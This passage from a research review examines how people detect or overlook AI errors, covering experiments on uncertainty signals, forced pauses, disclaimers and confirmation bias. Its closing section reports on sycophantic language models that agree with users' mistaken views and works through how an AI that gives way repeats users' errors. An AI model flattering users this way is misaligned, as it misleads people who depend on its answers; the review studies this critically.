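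The Google DeepMind experiment by Jain and colleagues offers a better comparison because it included unassisted raters. People who saw the evidence without a verdict were more accurate than those raters. Together, the two experiments support making evidence easy to access, though neither isolates what the evidence adds once people have seen the AI's conclusion.

Sources can also accidentally reveal an error, but they can look credible for poor reasons, just as a fluent answer can. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants became suspicious because links in the AI's answer were broken or irrelevant. In the fact-checking experiment, participants took figures and statistics as signs of a respectable source even though the documents did not name their sources.

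### Whether gains outlast the signal

If error signals teach people to recognise mistakes, some of the benefit should remain once the signals stop. None of the experiments above tested this for AI answers. The nearest evidence is from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), which followed 67 people for four weeks as they tried to tell real news items from fabricated ones.

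Participants attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, they judged four pairs of headlines and images on their own, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items on their own. The chatbot tried to correct mistaken judgments and confirm right ones. It was reliable on these items because the researchers had removed those it got wrong in testing.

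The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. When people began with the wrong judgment, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But people's accuracy on new items shown after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from fabricated news, while accuracy on real news stayed about the same. People became worse at telling real news from fabricated news, not more suspicious of all news, since greater suspicion would have led them to catch more fabrications and reject more real stories.

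It is less clear that the chatbot caused this decline. Rani and colleagues describe no control group that did the same tasks without the chatbot, so tiredness or waning interest over the month could explain part of it. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. Judgments at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because participants had not just been relying on the AI. These fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). Three sessions of correction produced no detectable learning, and the evidence that they did lasting damage is weak.

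The way the chatbot gave its corrections may have mattered. People whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fabrications unaided at the start of sessions (r = 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave the answer straight away tended to be worse (r = −0.31). These correlations are exploratory and are among many that the researchers calculated. Better participants may also have led the chatbot to respond differently.

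This experiment also does not show what would happen if users got feedback on an AI's mistakes. Its participants practised judging news with a reliable adviser, so they had no chance to learn when the adviser was wrong. The experiment does suggest that people can be told the right answer many times without learning to find it themselves.

### When the truth is unknown or the signal is wrong

Outside experiments, people often get no outcome feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot's edits to the covering letter, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. Professionals have the same problem. According to Wolczynski and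 colleagues, doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out.

The feedback users do get is likely to be selective. Maxim found out about his chatbot's visa mistake because an airline employee stopped him at the desk. Someone who takes a mediocre recommendation for a savings account may never learn that a better account existed. A user who learns only from obvious failures will come to distrust AI about visas but keep trusting it about savings.

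Checking an answer before making a decision can also fail. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets food scientists trace a chatbot's answer back to the facts it retrieved from a database of research findings. Six people with a background in the field tried it and used their own knowledge to recognise gaps in the database. But if the system had not retrieved a relevant fact and the user did not know it, nothing on the screen could reveal the omission. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but only half of those answers were right, no better than guessing.

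Users can see signs of doubt without waiting for an outcome, but these signs are only as good as the system's estimate of its own reliability. The fact-checking experiment illustrates this, though it was not designed to. Warren and colleagues balanced the AI's certainty against its correctness, so the certainty score could not help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants still accepted more verdicts with high certainty (62.6%) than with low certainty (46.5%). They could not tell from the score itself that it was uninformative.

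A weak signal of doubt can even lead users to miss more errors than they would with no signal. The user described earlier finds checking worthwhile only when she thinks an answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and she finds half of the errors in the answers she checks. Suppose 22 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong and she knows this rate. With no signal, she checks them all and catches 11 errors. If the system marks 10 answers as doubtful, and 6 of those are wrong, then only 16 of the other 90 are wrong. That is about 18%, so she checks only the marked answers and catches 3 errors.

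By her own reckoning she is better off, because she skips 90 checks that were barely worth the effort. But 19 errors now go uncaught instead of 11, which is worse for anyone else who relies on the answers.

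## Experiments on prompts to check and forced pauses

Prompts to check and forced pauses usually appear with every answer, right or wrong, so the user still has to work out which answers are wrong. A good uncertainty signal would show the user which ones to check. Prompts and pauses could still help by interrupting someone who would otherwise never consider checking.

Some interruptions demand much more of users than others. A standing disclaimer or a reminder to verify takes a second or two to read. A question about the answer needs some thought, and a partial explanation leaves users to complete the reasoning. A delay makes them wait, whether or not they use the time to think. Users who have to answer before seeing the AI's answer do the whole task themselves. The more demanding steps are called cognitive forcing functions, an idea that researchers on AI advice took from medicine, where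 examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and having to rule out an alternative.

Demanding steps made people reject more wrong answers, but often more right ones too. In a direct comparison, a plain disclaimer did at least as well as the demanding steps. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that users scrutinise answers more closely the more an interface demands of them.

### Waiting, asking and answering first

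In the founding experiment, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested both choices and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In 75% of cases, it picked the right ingredient to remove. In the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else, so a participant who looked carefully at the photograph had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

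The analysis covered 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person worked with two of several designs. In two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs were forcing functions:

- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
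- Participants chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

Another design had no AI. The third row of the table below is calculated from the other results and the AI's 75% accuracy.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing functions |
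|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions followed its suggestion less often and found the right ingredient three times as often, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Discrimination rose from about 8 points to 19, so this was more than general distrust. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right on three meals in four and people seem to have done slightly worse on those. That 5-point fall could be chance, but it applies to three times as many meals, so even a small one is enough to cancel a large gain where the AI was wrong.

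The improvement also depends on which choice is counted. When the AI was wrong, people removed the right ingredient and chose the best replacement only 9% of the time with forcing functions and 3% with the ordinary designs. The share who followed the AI's whole suggestion was 26% with forcing functions and 30% with the ordinary designs, which is not a significant difference.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing functions, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a 30-second wait works as well as answering first. The results for the on-demand button are also hard to interpret, because people who never clicked it avoided following wrong suggestions without scrutinising them.

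Participants' ratings only modestly support the claim that people dislike being made to think, though later researchers often cite this experiment as evidence for it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 versus 2.64). With the forcing functions, they also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 versus 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 versus 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They didn't find the task any harder.

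The evidence for a trade-off comes more from correlations. People who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system least. But participants rated the system after using it, and someone who has caught an AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the extra steps caused the dislike.

### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing functions are more helpful to people with a higher need for cognition, who tended to override more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. They split participants in half by their answers to four questions about that trait.

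In the half of participants with higher need for cognition, forcing functions cut the rate of following the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. The fall in the other half, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions also raised the rate of making the best complete swap from 2% to 11% in the higher half, while the rise from 3% to 6% in the lower half was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who already do well at such tasks and those who don't.

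This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. When the AI was wrong, both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The researchers tested each half separately, and finding a significant change in only one half doesn't show that the two changes differ. With ordinary designs, the lower half followed fewer wrong suggestions than the higher half, but mainly because they more often chose some other wrong ingredient (38% compared with 16%), so this wasn't a sign of scrutiny.

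People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, trusted and liked the forcing functions significantly less than the ordinary designs. People in the lower half on this trait rated the two kinds of design about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forcing functions to people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since they might benefit and seem willing to accept them.

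### Explanations with a gap

A partial explanation withholds some of the AI's reasoning so the user has to reconstruct it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments on this idea. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

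People who saw a partial explanation followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, and people who saw a full explanation followed fewer still. The results fit better with the idea that explanations help by making an answer easier to check. If the effort of filling the gap restored scrutiny, the partial explanation should have worked best. A user can compare an explained path with the network in front of her, much as people in the maze experiments could follow a highlighted route. Someone judging a factual claim often can't check an explanation this way, which may be why explanations did not improve discrimination in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

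### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research tested questions that direct the user's attention to something specific, which making users wait or answer first doesn't do. In their writing tasks, the AI sets out a plan and then writes a draft from it. A mistake in the plan carries over into a long, fluent draft, where it is harder to notice.

In the main experiment, 214 participants from Prolific all reviewed the same five plans and drafts, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Two of these, a short library notice and a persuasive essay, had no errors. The other three had one planted error each. The plan for analysing app reviews contained a faulty step, the plan for rewriting council minutes was missing a step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps.

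Participants rated how ready each draft was, answered their group's questions, rated it again and wrote feedback. One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The researchers judged from the written feedback whether each person had found the error, or had correctly found none.

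People who examined assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, followed by those who did both exercises, the control group and the what-if group. The assumptions group also had the lowest rates of overreliance and underreliance. It did significantly better than the what-if group on accuracy and overreliance, but not on underreliance. Neither examining assumptions nor doing both exercises was significantly better than the control condition, which had no question.

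A statistical model in the appendix seems to contradict even this. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it gives accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the unadjusted order. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the contradiction. One likely explanation is that they coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicts mistakes. The model also reverses the result for tasks, giving higher accuracy on those with planted errors, where unadjusted accuracy was lower. If the coding is backwards, adjusted accuracy was 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group. That gap is significant in one reported test but not in another, so the benefit of the assumptions exercise over no question remains uncertain.

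The assumptions question may also have worked partly as a hint. GPT-4o wrote several possible assumptions for participants to choose from, whereas the what-if questions came from a fixed template. Participants who examined assumptions therefore got a commentary on the plan as well as a request to think about it. An experiment would need a group that read the assumptions without answering anything to show whether the thinking or the commentary helped.

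In separate interviews, 12 people worked with both kinds of question and without any. The questions led some of them to look at steps they had skipped and to return to the source material. The assumptions question helped one person notice that the AI had relied on information missing from the task. The participants were probably more careful than usual because they were thinking aloud for a researcher.

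Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. In the main experiment, those who did both exercises rated them the most helpful, yet they did not clearly find more errors. Ghosh and colleagues write that users thought the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the ratings did not differ significantly. In the interviews, six of the 12 people preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. Seven named the version with no questions as the least useful, so users don't always resent the extra step. Two still wanted to work without the questions by default. One said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

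### Disclaimers and hidden answers

An interface can also give users something to think about without requiring a response. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a writing tool that continuously shows how closely a user's text matches the AI's suggestion. In an earlier study with 47 people, they had found that writers who saw AI suggestions produced text more similar to those suggestions. Four undergraduates who tried the tool while thinking aloud became more aware of how much they were reusing. However, a person can know they are reusing a sentence without noticing that it is false. Neither study tested whether users notice errors, and the 47 writers saw no wrong suggestions.

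Disclaimers are an even lighter intervention and much more common. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer with stronger interventions in a randomised experiment on 400 people recruited through Prolific. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again, and could earn a small bonus for accuracy both times. About half the advice on the reasoning questions was right.

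One group received plain advice. Another received the same advice with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability, a sign of doubt like those in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. The last group received advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the recommended answer.

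The table covers the reasoning questions on which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Right advice overridden | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only intervention after which people overrode more wrong advice and less right advice. With highlighting or hidden answers, they overrode more of both, though the increases for right advice were not statistically significant on their own.

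The evidence is too weak to conclude that the one-sentence disclaimer nearly tripled discrimination. Each person answered only two reasoning questions. The researchers tested several interventions on two tasks, and the disclaimer's advantage was just significant (p = 0.04) on their main measure, which compares how often people follow right and wrong advice. Final accuracy on the reasoning questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Blanchard and colleagues' review also found that general warnings had weaker effects than other cues.

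The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker in the jar estimates. Bo and colleagues counted advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate. People completely ignored 22% of bad advice with the disclaimer and 15% without it, but the difference was not significant. Both groups ignored 9% of good advice. The disclaimer did reduce the share of bad advice that people copied almost exactly, from 32% to 21%. The share of good advice they copied this way also fell, from 47% to 39%, though that fall could be chance.

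Hiding the AI's estimate made people discard both good and bad advice more often. The advice left out the final calculation, so participants had to do it themselves to learn the estimate. They completely ignored 43% of bad advice, up from 15%, and 33% of good advice, up from 9%. This resembles the general distrust that Ana showed in the earlier example.

Everyone in the disclaimer experiment answered before seeing the advice, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions, so the reminder was added to a more demanding step. The reminder may do less for someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so a reminder to verify could only lead them to think again. The experiment doesn't show whether it would lead anyone to check another source.

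### Why prompts fail

Users may stop noticing a prompt that appears every time. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that repeatedly prove unfounded. They suggest varying the disclaimer or showing it only when errors are likely. They did not test whether users came to ignore it, and an experiment with four questions could hardly have shown this. Buçinca and colleagues' study was also short, with participants spending about 15 minutes on the task. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested these methods in single sessions, so it isn't clear whether the effects last. Approval requests in deployed tools are a harder test of whether users keep paying attention, because they can appear many times a day.

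A user can also comply without thinking, by looking away during a 30-second wait or entering a careless first answer to reach the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues asked questions with no right or wrong responses and required participants to examine the assumptions behind only one step. Most participants seem to have taken the exercise seriously, since on average they examined more than one. They were also paid and offered a bonus for good feedback. Under a different incentive, Holstein and colleagues' participants often chose to solve a problem themselves and then submitted the answer the AI had just shown them.

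A prompt can help by making people put effort into checking the answer, but it can backfire if the effort goes into another part of the task. When the jar estimates were hidden, people had to work to find out what the answer was, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Asking people two kinds of question about a plan may have a similar drawback. Participants who did both exercises in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment found them more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone.

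The hardest problem is that a prompt gives the user no new knowledge, so it doesn't raise her chance of finding the error (d in the cost-benefit model). On their own, participants answered only 36% of the law school questions correctly, so many who reconsidered wrong advice had no better answer. But ability was not the only limit in the carbohydrate experiment. People without AI identified the right ingredient on 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, while those who had AI with forcing functions did so on only 27%. Many in the second group could presumably have found the right ingredient but still accepted the AI's suggestion or chose another wrong one.

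### Doctors and other professionals

Medical forcing functions rest on the assumption that doctors often already have the facts they need to avoid a mistake, and that a pause helps them put those facts together differently. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that many diagnostic errors come from bias or from combining information badly rather than from missing knowledge. They also cite research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance.

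Advice from a language model may contain errors that users can't detect just by pausing. If a chatbot invents an interaction between two drugs, a doctor who doesn't know the drugs needs to look it up, so a prompt that opens a reliable reference should help her more than a prompt to reflect. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to apply broadly because experts also take mental shortcuts, but their participants were replacing ingredients in pictures of meals. Ghosh and colleagues came closer to professional work by using realistic writing tasks and participants from several industries, although some participants didn't have jobs.

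Bo and colleagues suggest that avoiding overreliance matters more in medicine and law, where accepting one mistake can cause serious damage. A step that reduces overreliance could therefore be worthwhile even if it makes doctors reject more correct suggestions, provided those rejections lead to a second look rather than worse treatment.

### Whether friction costs more than it saves

Forced pauses of 30 seconds for each of 100 answers add up to 50 minutes of waiting. If 25 of those answers were wrong, then at the rates measured across all the forcing functions in the carbohydrate experiment, users would make about five more correct decisions where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right, a net gain of about one. For a user who values her time at $12 an hour, the pauses are worthwhile only if a mistake costs her at least $10. The real gain could easily be zero, because the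 measured difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

The objection is stronger when the AI is more accurate. If the same rates held when only 5% of answers were wrong, forcing functions would lower accuracy by almost 4 points, not counting the extra time they take. They would have no net effect on accuracy at an error rate of about 21%. For the hidden answers to reasoning questions, that rate is about 30%, counting only answers that contradict the user's own. These figures are rough because they treat small, uncertain losses on right answers as real.

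The objection is weaker for light interventions. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer, as people without it. People with hidden answers spent nearly twice as long on the jar estimates. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental workload between people who answered questions about the plan and people who didn't. A disclaimer that helps only a little may be worth showing, although participants rated advice as less helpful with any of the three interventions than with none.

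Designers can also reserve the time-consuming steps for doubtful answers, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a signal that marks 25 answers, including 8 wrong ones. Making users wait for all 1,000 answers takes more than eight hours and, at the rates above, corrects about two mistakes but turns about 50 right decisions into wrong ones. Making them wait only for the marked answers takes under 13 minutes, corrects one or two mistakes and turns about one right decision into a wrong one. The gain is still small and depends on a good signal, which the experiments on marked uncertainty often lacked.

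Answering first can help the user choose which answers to check, because it shows where she and the AI disagree. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and she is wrong 20% of the time, they err independently, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 24% of questions, and the AI will be wrong on about 21% of those, roughly four times its overall error rate. She can concentrate on checking those answers, but she has to attempt every question to find them. On the law school questions, participants spent longer on their first answer than on the advice. The method also fails when the AI makes the same tempting mistakes as people, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot did, because she has no disagreement to investigate.

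## Whether users scrutinise only the answers they dislike

Many people seem to examine an AI's answer mainly when they disagree with it, and they seem to do so unintentionally. In experiments, they accept AI advice that matches their own view almost automatically and take longer over advice that contradicts it. It is much less clear that they do this to protect a conclusion they want, because most of the experiments vary whether the AI agrees with what people already believe. A sensible person with no preferred conclusion would also be more suspicious of an answer that contradicts what she knows.

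Maxim's visa question shows how hard it is to tell whether users scrutinise only the answers they dislike. He didn't check ChatGPT's answer that he needed no visa, which was presumably what he hoped to hear. If the answer had been that he did need one, he would probably have ended up on the embassy's website, if only to apply. People often have to act on an unwelcome answer, and they may discover a mistake while doing so.

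### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews experiments in social psychology and distinguishes two goals that people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion. Kunda argues that an accuracy goal leads people to use the beliefs and rules of reasoning they consider most appropriate, while a directional goal leads them to use the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

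In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the unwelcome conclusion if they can't. But their search for evidence and arguments is biased. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures and think of reasons why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she could have built the opposite case from other things she knows.

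Applied to AI, the theory predicts that users will accept answers they like without checking them and look for faults in answers they dislike. A chatbot's fluent explanation may even give users a ready-made argument for the conclusion they want.

There are two simpler explanations. If users only want to save effort, they will check few answers of either kind. If they make reasonable use of what they know, they will check surprising answers more closely, because an answer that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be wrong. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s raised this second explanation as an objection to early research on motivated reasoning, arguing that people might draw flattering conclusions about themselves simply because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions seem plausible.

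To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to vary what people want independently of what they expect. Suppose a woman with headaches fears she has a brain tumour. If a symptom checker tells her the cause is tension, the answer is unexpected but welcome.

| How closely users check an answer | Expected, welcome | Expected, unwelcome | Unexpected, welcome | Unexpected, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
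| If they save effort | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| If they use prior knowledge | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Closely | Closely |
| If they reason towards a preferred answer | Hardly at all | Closely | Hardly at all | Closely |

In the cost-benefit model, when an answer surprises a user, her prior knowledge gives her good reason to raise p, her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong. Motivated reasoning would make p too low for welcome answers and too high for unwelcome ones. It could also raise c, the cost of checking, if she dreads what she might find.

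Shaw and Nave mention motivated reasoning, but their experiments didn't test it. In the problem about the price of a ball, for example, nobody has a reason to want the answer to be 10 cents rather than 5.

### Advice that confirms or contradicts a first opinion

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to diagnose eight patients each from short descriptions of their symptoms. For each case, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation from what they believed was an AI, and chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again. The recommendation supported their first choice in four cases and named a different diagnosis in the other four.

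The researchers wrote a short argument for every diagnosis in advance, so participants heard a plausible case for whichever one was recommended. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide after the recommendation | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

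Most people seem to have stopped thinking when the AI agreed with them, but paused for a few seconds when it disagreed. This difference fits the dual-process idea that people start to deliberate when they notice a conflict, and a wish to save effort would not by itself predict it. The extra time is only rough evidence of scrutiny, because people may have spent some of it choosing a different option. The averages are also closer together in a statistical model suited to such skewed data, at 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 seconds after disagreement.

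These participants gave up their diagnosis almost half of the time when the AI disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI could explain these changes. They base their case for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, mainly on the confidence ratings. In their view, someone equally sensitive to confirming and conflicting evidence would lose about as much confidence when the AI disagrees as they gain when it agrees.

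That argument does not account for people changing their answer. Suppose a participant gives her first diagnosis a 50% chance of being right and each of the two alternatives 25%. She believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and that, when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick either wrong option. If the AI agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to 82%. If it disagrees, that chance falls to 26%, and the AI's diagnosis now has a 61% chance of being right. She should therefore switch to the AI's diagnosis and be somewhat more confident than before. Without any bias, her confidence rises by 32 percentage points when the AI agrees and 11 when it disagrees. In the study, participants who switched also became slightly more confident, by 0.24 points on the seven-point scale.

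The confidence of participants who kept their diagnosis despite the AI's disagreement is harder to explain, because it fell by only 0.36 points. Someone who starts out 80% sure should rise to 95% if the same AI agrees and fall to 59% if it disagrees, so the fall should be larger than the rise. The small drop could be a sign of bias, or the people who kept their diagnosis may have been those who thought little of the AI and so had no reason to change their confidence much, whether it agreed or not.

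Participants also had no personal reason to prefer one diagnosis, except that they had already chosen it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that people judging their own symptoms might cling harder to an explanation they hope for or fear. They might also give the AI less weight because they feel they know their own bodies better.

Professionals also prefer advice that matches their judgment. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI on assessing patients and deciding how urgently each needed care. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers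 and a mock predictive policing system, officers followed recommendations that fitted their intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect officers' trust in them.

An experienced clinician or police officer has good reason to doubt advice that contradicts her judgment, so this behaviour may be sensible. Professionals who trust their own judgment can correct a faulty AI, but both groups of researchers recognise that a good AI will have trouble correcting those who are biased.

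Researchers who study public officials use the term selective adherence for following an algorithm's advice when it fits a belief or stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In an experiment on evaluating teachers, people were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A stereotype is a much less defensible reason than clinical experience for believing a prediction, but it is still a belief about what is likely, and people can hold it without wanting the teacher to fail. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem may have little to do with AI.

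Agreement between a user and an AI does the most harm when both are wrong. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, pathologists estimated what percentage of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect that Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect.

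### Finding errors in the reasons for a verdict

If people scrutinise unwelcome answers more closely, they should find more errors in them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer than most to measuring this, because they asked participants whether an AI's reasoning contained an error. Each of 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a picture and a description of one moral situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the AI's reasons for it. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the AI with similar judgments.

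Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. People who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors, although the link was fairly weak (r = −0.29). Agreement correlated much more strongly with trust (r = 0.82).

Agreement could lead people to miss errors, or missing errors could lead them to agree. A person who likes a verdict may read the reasons less carefully, but a person who finds a contradiction also has grounds to reject the verdict. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement causes inattention. An experiment could test whether it does by asking people for their own opinion of the situation before showing them the AI's verdict.

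Even when the explanation was sound, people who agreed less with the verdict were more likely to report an error. Some of them may have called the reasoning faulty to express their dislike of the verdict. If so, their attitude to unwelcome answers resembled Ana's general distrust, and part of the extra criticism that such answers receive would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Choosing an adviser who disagrees

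People don't always seem to want agreement. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday moral dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers first measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and used the results to write the advisers' replies. A participant who put the people close to her above achievement would have seen replies like these:

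- Keep the family time, because being there is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because declining now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money will help you care for your family.

Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the option those values did not favour, as in the third reply (40% of choices). The adviser that shared their values and recommended the favoured option received 31%, and the one that matched only on the option received 29%. The researchers suggest that people may welcome an alternative when the reasons for it appeal to their values.

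A simpler explanation for the result is that participants always picked an adviser who agreed with them. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who preferred it had two advisers to choose between, while those who preferred the other option had only one. Together, the two advisers that recommended the option favoured by participants' values received 60% of the choices. The researchers inferred that option from the questionnaire, not from participants' own decisions about the dilemmas. If participants' real preferences went against their measured values 40% of the time, always picking an adviser who agreed with them would produce much the same results.

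The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing how the advisers would respond. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance shifted by about 13 points towards the adviser that matched both their values and their favoured option, although no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants refused to use any of the advisers for 12% of tasks when the AI would only advise and for 38% when it would act on their behalf.

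An adviser who disagrees might lead a user to look at the question again, but this experiment didn't test that. It measured which adviser people would choose, not whether anyone reconsidered a decision or checked a reason.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues cite evidence that models can agree with users' incorrect stated views, and that people favour AI responses that agree with their own views. One of the works they cite, a 2026 *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, states its conclusion in its title, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

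If disagreement prompts users to scrutinise answers, a model that gives way to them gives them less reason to do so. In the earlier example, the user is wrong on 20% of questions, the AI is wrong on 5%, and they never make the same mistake. Suppose she tells the AI her answer first, and it adopts her answer in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed.

| Per 100 questions | Independent AI | AI that gives way half of the time |
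|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 24 | 12 |
| AI wrong, and it disagrees with the user | 5 | 2.5 |
| AI wrong, and it agrees with the user | 0 | 10 |
| AI wrong in total | 5 | 12.5 |

The AI now repeats 10 of her 20 mistakes, and it is wrong two and a half times as often as before. When it disagrees with her, it is still wrong about 21% of the time, so she couldn't tell from the remaining disagreements that it has changed. If she checks only where they disagree, she will miss four-fifths of its errors. A designer who makes users answer first would therefore do well to hide those answers from the model.

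The diagnosis experiment imitates a model that flatters its users fairly well, because in half of the cases the recommendation supported whatever the participant had just chosen. This agreement was no evidence that participants were right, but it raised their confidence by almost a full point, and they usually confirmed their choice within seconds. They could reasonably take the agreement as independent, since the system contradicted them just as often. People whose chatbot nearly always agrees with them might learn to discount its approval. The recordings were also scripted, so the experiment can't show how people check the answers of a live chatbot that flatters them over a long conversation.

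Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also tested whether the voice giving the advice mattered. Half of the recommendations came in an expressive, human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and the rest in a flat, machine-like one. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but it did not significantly affect their diagnoses, confidence or decision times. Both voices sounded fairly artificial, so a more convincing one might still have an effect. On this evidence, making a chatbot sound less warm would help little if it still agreed with everything users said.

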